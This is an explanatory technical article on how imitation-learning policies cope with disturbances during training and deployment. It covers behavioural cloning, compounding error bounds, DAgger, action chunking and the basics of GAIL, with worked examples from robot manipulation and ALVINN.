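# Robustness of imitation learning to disturbances in training and in deployment

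## What are training disturbances and test disturbances in imitation learning?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an expert. The expert can be a person steering a robot by remote control, a hand-written control program or another trained network. Imitation learning suits tasks such as driving or handling objects, where showing good behaviour is easier than writing a numerical score for it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) dates the field's beginnings to the late 1980s and lists robotics, video games, healthcare and text generation among its uses.

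A disturbance is anything that disrupts the training or use of a program that learns by imitation, such as a bump to the robot's arm, a noisy sensor, a mislabelled recording, or a surface more slippery than expected. A training disturbance occurs while the program is learning and changes what it learns. A test disturbance occurs after training, when the program is in use, and changes the conditions under which it has to apply what it learned. A program that is robust to one kind may not be robust to the other.

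### The vocabulary, on one task

*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2024) compares six algorithms on a simulated assembly task. A robot with two arms on a rotating torso carries a part with four holes to a fixed part with four pegs and pushes it on. The holes are only 1 mm wider than the 10 mm pegs.

The *state* is the situation of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. The robot can't observe all of it, so it works from an *observation*, here 36 numbers that give its hands' positions relative to the target, their distances from the pegs, and the forces on the grippers. (Much of the literature calls both the "state", and the difference matters only when a sensor is faulty.) An *action* is what the robot does next, here 18 numbers that specify a small shift and rotation for each hand. A *policy* is a rule, usually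 a neural network, that chooses an action from the current state or observation. The notation $\pi(a \mid s)$ means the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$.

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and the actions an expert took in them. In the peg task, the expert is a scripted controller that follows a stored path to the pegs and then uses feedback to line up the holes. The algorithms learned from at most 200 of its demonstrations. A *rollout* is one run of a policy in the environment, in which the policy's actions determine the later states. The *horizon*, $T$, is the number of steps in a rollout, and the *return* is the total reward over those steps. Drolet and colleagues built a reward that favours staying close to the expert's path, subtracts a penalty for time and adds a large bonus for completing the insertion. They used this reward only to score the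 policies, not to train them.

### Copying and practising

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: the recorded state is the question and the expert's action is the answer. The objective is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\tau_E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the network and $\tau_E$ for the expert's recorded trajectories. For each recorded state, the training procedure computes the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action, and then shifts the weights to raise the average logarithm of that probability. If the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted action $\mu_\theta(s)$, the logarithm equals $-\lVert a-\mu_\theta(s)\rVert^2$ up to constants, so cloning amounts to minimising the squared distance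 between the predicted action and the recorded one.

Every state in this formula comes from the expert. The formula has no term for what happens after the policy acts, and it treats the recorded pairs as independent. Santana (2025) points out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that this independence assumption simplifies the computation but ignores how consecutive actions within a trajectory depend on each other. Cloning reduces the *on-expert error*, which is how far the policy's actions differ from the expert's on states drawn from the demonstrations.

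In *adversarial imitation*, the policy runs repeatedly in an environment while a classifier called the *discriminator* learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The discriminator's score is the policy's reward, so the policy improves by becoming harder to distinguish from the expert. The standard example is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

The practice is expensive. GAIL needed 128,000 training rollouts per policy on the peg task, about two days of computing, where cloning needs none.

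### Where a disturbance can enter

| Where it enters | Disturbance | Example in the peg task | Which learners it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Push during execution | Something knocks the arm while the expert carries the part, and the expert corrects | Cloning and adversarial |
| Demonstrations | Wrongly recorded action | The expert moves the hand left and the log has it moving right | Cloning and adversarial |
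| Demonstrations | Poor trajectories mixed in | Some of the 200 recordings come from an operator who misses the pegs | Cloning and adversarial |
| Practice environment | Noise | Readings or commands carry random errors while the policy practises | Adversarial only |
| Practice environment | Wrong dynamics | The simulator has too little friction between part and pegs | Adversarial only |
| Deployment | Observation noise | The position reading is off by a few millimetres | Cloning and adversarial |
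| Deployment | Action noise or delay | The hand moves too far, or too late | Cloning and adversarial |
| Deployment | Changed dynamics | The part is heavier than the one in the demonstrations | Cloning and adversarial |
| Deployment | Unusual starting state | The part lies where no demonstration began | Cloning and adversarial |

The rows for demonstrations overlap, because the same physical event can fall under two of them. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes noisy demonstrations for the video game BeamRider, in which a random action replaced the chosen one with a set probability, from 1% to 50%. If the log keeps the action the expert intended, the random action works like a push that moves the game into an unplanned state, but every recorded action is still a good one. If the log keeps the random action instead, the data contain wrong actions. Some researchers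 disturb the expert on purpose and record the intended action, a practice called *noise injection*. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends adding noise during the expert's execution as a simple aid to cloning. So "noisy demonstrations" can harm or help learning, depending on which action was recorded.

Wrong dynamics are the best-studied disturbance to the practice environment. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) addresses imitators that must learn under different physics from the expert's, such as half the gravity. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (2022) isolates the practice stage more cleanly, because only the physics used in practice are wrong. The expert acts under default physics, which stand in for the real world. The imitator practises in a simulator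 with the wrong joint friction or body mass, and the finished policy then runs under the default physics.

Deployment has the longest list of possible faults. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 of them for vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It groups the faults by where they enter the control loop: the camera image, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own joints and hand, the command on its way to the motors, or the scene itself. It introduces them only during evaluation, so they do not affect training. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task the same and changes the robot's hardware and setup, including how strongly the motors respond to a command, how often the controller updates, and the height of the table.

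### Why "training time" is ambiguous

In behavioural cloning, a training disturbance is a disturbance in the data, because training consists of fitting a network to a fixed dataset of demonstrations. An adversarial learner also has a practice environment, and noise can affect either one independently. In the survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, nearly all the cloning methods learn offline, from fixed data, while all but one of the adversarial methods learn online, by interaction. The claim "GAIL is robust to noise in training" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies where the noise is. A *demonstration disturbance* affects the demonstrations, a *practice disturbance* affects the practice environment, and a *deployment disturbance* affects the finished policy.

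The peg experiment shows how easily training and test disturbances can be mixed. In its noisiest version, Drolet and colleagues multiplied groups of action and observation values by random factors between 0.7 and 1.3 and added random offsets. The noisy expert actions went into the dataset and also drove the arms. GAIL practised in the same noisy environment, and every finished policy was scored there. A high score is evidence of robustness to the combined disturbances, but it cannot show whether a method coped with bad data, benefited from noisy practice, or withstood noise in deployment. The combination also differs between methods, because cloning, unlike GAIL, does not practise in the environment.

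### Pushes from outside and errors from within

A policy can leave the expert's path without any help from outside, since no network copies the expert exactly. Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, so that the expert's action is $\pi_E(s_t)$. Let the policy's action differ from it by an error $e_t$, and let an outside disturbance $w_t$ strike the command on its way to the motors. The next state is then

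$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\; \pi_E(s_t) + e_t + w_t\big),$$

where $f$ stands for the physics. Only the sum of $e_t$ and $w_t$ enters. A policy that aims two millimetres too far left and a bump that shifts the hand two millimetres to the left put the part in the same wrong place, beyond the millimetre that the pegs allow. The expert's recordings cluster around successful insertions. If none of them passes through that place, the policy has no example of what to do there, whatever brought it there.

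Failures in robot tests often combine an outside disturbance with the policy's own error. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports a task in which a robot had to grasp a spoon again after it fell into a bowl or a person moved it. The method under test, SiLRI, succeeded in 80% of the disturbed trials. On another task, hanging up a decorative knot, disturbances cut its success rate by 47%, mainly because the policy failed to close the gripper once it was above the knot. The percentages are coarse, with 15 trials per task, but it is plausible that disturbances often do harm by exposing policy errors that don't appear in the undisturbed task.

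The cause of a failure is rarely clear from the outcome alone. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup, where the position estimate may be stale, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late. The distinction between training and test disturbances still matters because they need different remedies. Better or more plentiful demonstrations can shrink $e_t$ but not $w_t$, which would affect a perfect copy of the expert just as much. The only defence against $w_t$ is a policy that can recover from it.

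### Covariate shift

The statistical name for this problem of missing states is *covariate shift*. The inputs that a model meets in use follow a different distribution from the inputs in its training data, while the right answer to each input stays the same. Write $\ell(s)$ for the policy's error in state $s$, $d_E$ for the distribution of states that the expert visits and $d_\pi$ for the distribution that the policy visits in its own rollouts. Cloning lowers

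$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E}[\ell(s)], \quad\text{but deployment depends on}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}[\ell(s)].$$

The averages can differ greatly if $d_\pi$ puts weight on states that $d_E$ hardly covers. A second measure is therefore needed besides on-expert error. The *rollout error* is how far the policy's own trajectory, or its return, departs from the expert's. Santana traces the mismatch to many sources, including networks too small to reproduce the expert, finite data, random dynamics, noisy sensors, control delays and imperfect demonstrators. The mismatch also grows during a rollout, because a small error leads to a less familiar state and that state leads to a larger error. This is called compounding error.

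Some deployment disturbances go beyond covariate shift. When the dynamics change, the correct action in a given state can change too. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* illustrates this with an expert policy that performs poorly when gravity is halved, so even a perfect copy of that expert would do the same. With observation noise, the part may be exactly where it was in the demonstrations while the sensor reading places it somewhere else, so the policy acts on the wrong position.

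### ALVINN

The problem is as old as imitation learning. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, which Pomerleau presented in *ALVINN* in 1988, learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than from a driver, and steered the van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already planned to train on real driving, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need to learn how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

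Two years later, the van learned from a human driver. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the difficulty with this approach. A competent driver keeps to the centre of the road, so the recordings never show the van off course or recovering. The driver could swerve on purpose to provide examples of recovery, but swerving in traffic is dangerous, and the network would also learn to swerve off the road unless someone switched off learning while the driver steered away from the centre.

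Pomerleau instead generated the missing states in software, which shifted and rotated each camera image 14 times, by up to 1.25 metres and 6 degrees, to show the road as it would look from a displaced van. For each new image, a simple steering model calculated the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. After about five minutes of training while a person drove at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The paper reports no run without the shifted images, so it shows that the whole method worked but not how much the shifting contributed. The method also depends on geometry, which on a fairly flat road makes it possible to calculate both the view from a metre to the left and the steering that corrects for it. The force readings of a gripper that has jammed a part against a peg cannot be calculated so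 easily.

ALVINN was also subject to other disturbances from the table. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) reports that drivers sometimes steered the wrong way for a moment, which left images with incorrect steering directions in the training set. The set held 200 images, and each update replaced 15 of them. Ten of the 15 were the images on which the network had the lowest error, chosen to keep it from overlearning easy stretches of road. Replacing only low-error images would have let the incorrect examples accumulate, since the network could never fit them, so Pomerleau chose the other five at random.

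A dirt road with a ditch along its right side caused a different problem. The network drove well in the direction it had been trained on, but swerved from side to side when the van came back the other way. An inspection of the network's internal units showed that it had come to rely on the ditch because the edges of the road were faint, and the ditch was now on the left.

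## Why does a cloned policy drift away from its demonstrations?

Pomerleau's shifted camera images kept one van on the road, but they don't show how much damage a small copying error does in general. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gave what became the standard answer for behavioural cloning, an upper bound on the damage that grows with the square of the horizon. Work since 2024 has revised that answer, finding that the horizon makes no difference on some tasks and that the damage can grow exponentially with it on others.

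### From one wrong action to a lost rollout

Suppose actions are discrete, like the buttons of a game controller, so the policy's action either matches the expert's or doesn't. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability of a mismatch at step $t$ in states the expert visits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a rollout of $\pi$.

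Until its first wrong action, the policy's rollout is the same as the expert's. The chance that the first wrong action falls on step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on the policy may be in states that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps that remain, where the expert would have paid nothing. Adding up the cases gives

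$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_E) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2 .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10 lost steps. If the policy could correct every error immediately, it would lose one step per error, and the expected loss would be $\varepsilon T = 0.1$ steps.

The figure of 10 belongs to an unlucky case in which all the risk falls on the first step, where the policy has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong and losing all 100 steps. If the risk is the same at every step, the middle expression, which is still quadratic in $T$, gives 5.05. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an imitation problem in which a cloned policy loses on the order of $\varepsilon T^2$, so the quadratic growth is not an artefact of a loose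 proof. They also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using its own last output as the next input. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

### Labels for the learner's own states

The quadratic term arises because $\varepsilon$ describes the policy on the expert's states, while the cost depends on the policy's own. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several episodes in which control passes gradually from the expert to the learner. One version needs a separate policy for every time step, which is impractical when $T$ is large. Ross and colleagues replaced it a year later with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which works as follows:

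1. The expert performs the task, and a policy learns from the recordings by cloning.
2. The policy runs in the environment, and the expert supplies the correct action for each state that the policy reached.
3. These labelled states join the dataset, and a new policy learns from everything gathered so far.

Steps 2 and 3 then repeat. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that later policies will never visit.

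The proof of the linear bound imagines a rollout in which the policy acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert then takes over. Moving the handover one step later adds cost only if the policy's action at that step is wrong. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert acts from the next step onwards, and let $\varepsilon'$ be the policy's error rate on the states it visits itself. Moving the handover through all $T$ steps gives

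$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi_E) + u\,T\,\varepsilon' .$$

The quantity $u$ measures *recoverability*. A car 20 centimetres off its line is easy to bring back, so $u$ is small. In the peg task, if a part falls out of the robot's reach, the robot fails for the rest of the rollout, so $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

DAgger's guarantee holds for at least one of the policies it produces, provided it runs for a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. The error rate in the guarantee is the lowest that any single policy can reach on all the states in the dataset. A network too small to learn both the normal path and the recoveries may therefore gain little from DAgger. In tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed the earlier methods.

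DAgger also needs an expert who can give the correct action in thousands of states that the learner's mistakes produced, which may be expensive or impossible. Its labels cover only the states that the learner's own errors lead to, so a shove during deployment can still put a robot in a state that neither the expert nor the learner has visited.

### When the horizon drops out

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, for an important class of problems, cloning is not inherently worse than methods that query the expert, although the bounds above had suggested otherwise for more than a decade.

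Let $q$ be the probability that the policy would disagree with the expert at least once along a whole expert trajectory. A rollout without disagreement incurs no extra loss, so the expected extra loss is at most $q$ times the largest possible loss. The quadratic bound follows from estimating $q$ by adding up the error rates of the individual steps, which gives $q \le \varepsilon T$. Foster and colleagues bound $q$ directly. Cloning with the log loss, the objective introduced earlier, adds up the log-probabilities of the expert's actions. Their sum is the log-probability of the whole trajectory, apart from terms that depend only on the physics. Training therefore picks the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most likely, and standard statistical theory guarantees that $q$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, however long each one is. The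 bound also applies to the policy's own rollouts, because they coincide with the expert's trajectories until the first disagreement.

The resulting guarantee, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

$$\text{lost return} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward that a rollout can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies among which the training procedure chooses. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, 1,400 demonstrations hold the loss to about a tenth of $R$, whether a rollout lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

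The horizon disappears only if the expert is deterministic, the candidate policies include the expert's own, and the total reward stays within a fixed $R$, as in a task that gives a single reward for success. The same network weights must also serve every time step, since separate weights for each step would make $\log|\Pi|$ grow with $T$. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows linearly with the horizon, which earlier theory had guaranteed only for methods like DAgger. Foster and colleagues also proved that in this setting no method can guarantee better than linear growth on every problem, even if it can query the expert and a wrong action sets it back only one step. They caution that querying may still help in practice, for instance when the network cannot represent the expert exactly.

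An expert who acts partly at random, as people usually do, is harder to copy. With rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can then grow with $T^2$ again, unless errors are recoverable.

Foster and colleagues cloned experts on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on the Atari game BeamRider, and varied the length of the task. They scaled rewards to remove the effect of length. For a given number of demonstrations, the loss stayed level on Walker2d and fell slightly on BeamRider as the task grew longer. The longer demonstrations also contained more recorded steps, which helps explain why a longer task need not be harder to learn.

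### Errors measured as distances

Robots mostly have continuous actions, and for them the probability of a mismatch is useless as a measure. A hand that moves 4.001 mm where the expert moved 4 mm has not matched the expert, though the difference may not matter. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measure distances instead. In the notation used here, their on-expert error is

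$$E_{\text{expert}}(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi_E,\;a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big\lVert a_t-\pi_E(s_t)\big\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where the expert generates the states and the policy only proposes actions for them. The rollout error compares what happens when each of them acts:

$$E_{\text{rollout}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

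The cost $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and changes by no more than the state and action do, so a tiny displacement can't produce a large cost by itself. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* defines a rollout error without a cost function. The policy and the expert start from the same state, and the error sums the squared distances between their states and between their actions, capped at 1 per step so that one extreme rollout can't dominate the average.

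Whether small action errors stay small depends on the physics, and control theory has a term for the favourable case. A system is *incrementally stable* if two copies of it, started in different states and given different actions, forget those differences over time. In the exponential version, constants $C \ge 1$ and $0<\rho<1$ exist such that

$$\lVert s_{t+1}-s'_{t+1}\rVert \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\lVert s_1-s'_1\rVert \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\lVert a_k-a'_k\rVert .$$

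The first term bounds the remaining effect of the initial difference, and the sum bounds that of the differences in action, with the oldest counting least. If $C=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, an initial gap of 8 mm shrinks to at most 1 mm after three steps when both copies receive the same actions. A system is *open-loop stable* if the bound holds for action sequences fixed without regard to the state. It is *closed-loop stable* with the expert if the bound holds when the expert acts and $a_k$ and $a'_k$ are disturbances added to the expert's actions.

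Closed-loop stability limits how far external disturbances can move a perfect copy of the expert from its undisturbed path. If no disturbance to the command exceeds $w$, the copy stays within $Cw/(1-\rho)$ of that path. Stability does not guarantee a similar limit on the drift caused by an imperfect copy's own errors, because those errors can compound.

### Two worlds with the same demonstrations

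Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of tasks that looks as harmless as possible. The physics and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable both with the expert and without. From $n$ demonstrations, a learner can bring the on-expert error down to the order of some small number $\eta_n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. Yet for any method that returns a smooth policy, some task in the family has a rollout error of at least

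$$C_2 \min\{\,1.05^{T}\eta_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\,\},$$

where $C_2$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply the policy's actions change with the state and how sharply that relation bends. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 131 for 100 steps and over 17,000 for 200, until the error reaches the cap. The policy may be random, as long as its randomness is the same in every state.

The core of the proof is a pair of two-dimensional systems. With one choice of the free parameter in the construction, they are

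$$\text{World A:}\quad x' = 1.2x + 0.3y + a_x,\qquad y' = -0.3x + 0.6y + a_y$$
$$\text{World B:}\quad x' = -0.95x + 0.3y + a_x,\qquad y' = 0.6y + a_y$$

where $x$ and $y$ describe the state, $a_x$ and $a_y$ are the actions, and a prime marks the next step. With no action at all, both worlds settle to zero. The demonstrations here all begin with $x=0$. The expert sets $a_x=-0.3y$ and $a_y=0$, which keeps $x$ at zero while $y$ shrinks by 40% per step. The recordings from the two worlds are identical.

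A smooth policy that copies this behaviour has the form $a_x = -0.3y + kx$ near zero, and the data do not determine $k$ because $x$ never varied. Once a small error elsewhere in the task moves $x$ slightly away from zero, each step multiplies $x$ by $1.2+k$ in world A and by $-0.95+k$ in world B. For $x$ to shrink, $k$ must be below $-0.2$ in world A and above $-0.05$ in world B, so no single value works in both. The best compromise, $k=-0.125$, makes $x$ grow by 7.5% per step in either world.

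The learner fails because it copies only half of a feedback rule. In world A, a positive $x$ pushes $y$ down, which in turn pulls $x$ back. The expert visibly subtracts $0.3y$, which cancels that pull, but the part of the expert's rule that replaces the pull never appears in the data. The learner would have been safe if it had done nothing, or if it had known the physics and could therefore choose the right $k$. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a learned policy stabilises the true system, its rollout error is at most a fixed multiple of its on-expert error, whatever the horizon.

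Their simulations on this construction largely matched the proof. During training, the rollout cost of ordinary cloning rose while the *validation loss*, the error on demonstrations held back from training, fell. Random actions had a lower cost than any of the learned policies, because the system absorbs random errors, so they don't accumulate.

Validation loss can also mislead in the other direction. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, on simulated manipulation tasks. Late in training, the loss on held-out demonstrations rose for the final stages of refinement, a sign of overfitting, while the average success rate could keep improving. On-expert error is therefore a poor guide to rollout error, even when comparing two versions of the same network.

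If the system is stable only while the expert controls it, the factor worsens to $2^T$ for every possible policy, including random ones and ones with memory. In the worst case, the learner then needs more information, because no change to the learner itself can help. If the expert's own trajectories are sufficiently spread out, the factor for cloning grows only linearly in $T$, and noise injection is one way to spread them. The lower bounds cover every method that works from the recordings alone, including offline reinforcement learning. They don't cover an adversarial learner that practises in the environment, because it would observe what happens when $x$ is not zero.

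### Why the two results are compatible

Foster and colleagues removed the horizon from their error bound, while Simchowitz and colleagues found error that grows exponentially with the horizon. The two results are compatible because the first guarantee depends on making $q$, the chance of any mismatch along a trajectory, small. This is possible when the policy chooses among a few buttons or words, but generally not when it imitates a deterministic expert with continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning an unknown function from $n$ exact samples, where the function is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and its slope never exceeds 1. The learner can get within about $1/n$ of the right value but may never match it exactly. So $q$ can stay at 1 while the distance goes to zero, and a bound proportional to $q$ is then uninformative.

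Rounding the actions to a grid doesn't restore the guarantee. Even if a policy matches the rounded actions exactly, the rounding introduces small errors that the physics can also amplify.

The two results also differ in what they assume about mismatches. Foster and colleagues make no assumption about the physics and allow any mismatch to ruin the rollout, so their guarantee requires mismatches to be rare. With continuous actions, mismatches happen at every step, and the outcome depends on whether the system shrinks or magnifies them. Simchowitz and colleagues show that some benign-looking tasks magnify them, but not that most tasks do. In Walker2d, where actions are continuous, cloning showed no extra loss as the task grew longer.

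### Executing several actions before looking again

The worst case for stable systems applies only to policies that choose each action smoothly from the current state. *Action chunking* breaks that condition without changing the data. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, executes $\ell$ of them without using new observations, and then predicts again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that with long enough chunks, the rollout error is at most a constant times the on-expert error, and the constant doesn't depend on $T$.

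The theorem's main condition is that the true system is open-loop stable. In worlds A and B, the harm came from $k$, the policy's reaction to a value of $x$ that was absent from its training data. During a chunk the policy doesn't react to $x$, so the deviation follows the physics and eventually dies out. The theorem requires a minimum chunk length because a deviation can grow before it shrinks. In world A, it grows to about 1.6 times its initial size. The minimum length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants, so short chunks can be enough. Each chunk must also be a plan that would be stable under some model of the physics, even an inaccurate one.

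Open-loop stability is common in robot arms because many policies output a target position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there and corrects small deviations. Simulated running robots often lack such a controller. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, chunking made cloning much worse.

In the paper's main robot-arm test, the tool-hang task from the robomimic benchmark, a simulated arm assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it. The expert was a trained network that observed the full state and always took the same action in the same state. The cloned policies learned from 100 of its trajectories and differed in how many actions they predicted at once. Each was tested with different chunk lengths, meaning the number of predicted actions it executed before predicting again. Slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of predicted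 actions mattered much less. Earlier work had attributed the benefit of chunking to pauses in human demonstrations or to information missing from the policy's observations, but neither was present here.

### What chunking costs

A policy can't respond to anything new until it finishes the current chunk of actions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that prominent systems execute up to a second of movement this way, and argues that chunking mostly compensates for a different weakness, the policy's lack of memory. Most cloned policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, whereas a human demonstrator remembers what happened earlier. The demonstrator may pause, or line up a part three times before inserting it. A policy that sees two frames can't tell how long it has paused or how many times it has tried. If it chooses a new action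 at every step, it may hover indefinitely, but executing a long chunk carries it past the ambiguous moment.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot screws a leg into a table top. Each policy received two frames, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them. Policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded most often when they executed an intermediate number of actions. Those trained on demonstrations from a script that chose its actions from the two latest states alone did best when they executed one action at a time. When the researchers added pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignments to the script, an intermediate number was best again. Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between human and scripted demonstrations.

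They also tested directly for compounding errors. With only 100 scripted demonstrations, executing four actions at a time worked best, as the theory of compounding error suggests. With 200 or more, that advantage disappeared. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, in which an expert corrects the policy's failures, barely changed the best number of actions to execute at a time.

This narrows the dispute over tool-hang, because that experiment also used 100 trajectories. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small dataset inflated the compounding error there, which fits their own results. They also suggest that the tool-hang expert, which succeeded only about 70% of the time, became history-dependent once its failed runs were filtered out. This second explanation is less convincing, because an expert that always takes the same action in the same state still does so in the runs that remain, as long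 as the recorded state is complete. On the present evidence, compounding error is a good reason to chunk actions when data are scarce, but the demonstrator's dependence on history better explains the benefit of chunking when data are plentiful. Both sets of experiments fit the theory, because a large amplification factor does little harm once the policy's error on the expert's states is small enough.

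The obvious remedy for a policy that lacks memory is to add it. With 1,000 demonstrations from the history-dependent script, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. Zeng and colleagues then trained real two-armed robots to tip a single pill out of a bottle and to slide a slip of paper into a tight plastic bag. The table gives the success rates over 20 trials each.

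| Task | Frames received | 2 actions executed | 4 actions executed | 8 actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pill | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper slip | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

The longest chunks did best on both tasks with two frames, and the shortest did best with eight. Twenty trials are too few to show that the best eight-frame policy beats the best two-frame policy, since the confidence intervals overlap widely. The evidence for the reversal is stronger, because it appears on both robot tasks and in the simulations. The decline at 12 frames suggests that more memory also has a drawback, because longer inputs need more data.

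Nobody pushed the robot or moved the objects in these experiments, so the benefit of frequent observation came from correcting the policy's own errors. Outside disturbances would probably increase that benefit. If something bumps the hand mid-chunk, the low-level controller may correct the error by pulling the hand back to its target. But if someone moves the pill bottle mid-chunk, the controller still brings the hand to the bottle's old position.

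## How does adversarial imitation respond when it is knocked off course?

During training, an adversarial learner collects data on the states that its own mistakes lead to, which a cloned policy lacks. It gets a score for what it does in those states, so it can learn recoveries that no expert demonstrated. Those recoveries help after deployment only if training conditions resembled deployment and the score favoured returning to the expert's path.

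### One round of GAIL

The standard algorithm comes from Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. It starts with a set of expert trajectories, a policy network and a discriminator network $D$. For any state and action, $D(s,a)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the pair came from the policy rather than the expert. Training repeats four steps:

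1. The current policy runs in the practice environment, and the program records its states and actions.
2. The discriminator's weights shift to raise $D$ on the policy's pairs and lower it on the expert's.
3. Each of the policy's pairs earns the reward $-\log D(s,a)$, which is high where the pair looks like the expert's.
4. A reinforcement-learning step makes actions more likely if high total rewards followed them. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one step, because the reward estimates are noisy.

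Together the two networks play a game with the objective

$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The discriminator's updates raise this quantity, and the policy's updates lower it. The term $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy's actions are, and a positive $\lambda$ favours randomness. Ho and Ermon ran tests on nine control tasks and set $\lambda$ to zero for all but one.

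### Matching where the expert goes

The expectations in this objective run over *occupancy*, the distribution of states and actions that a policy produces when it runs. With a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which gives later steps less weight, the occupancy is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the *effective horizon*, which is 100 steps for $\gamma=0.99$.

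For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is $D^*=\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$, where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy. Substituting $D^*$ into the objective with $\lambda=0$ gives $2D_{\text{JS}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)-2\log 2$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero only if they are identical. So the policy can reach the minimum only if it visits the same states as the expert, equally often, and acts the same way in them.

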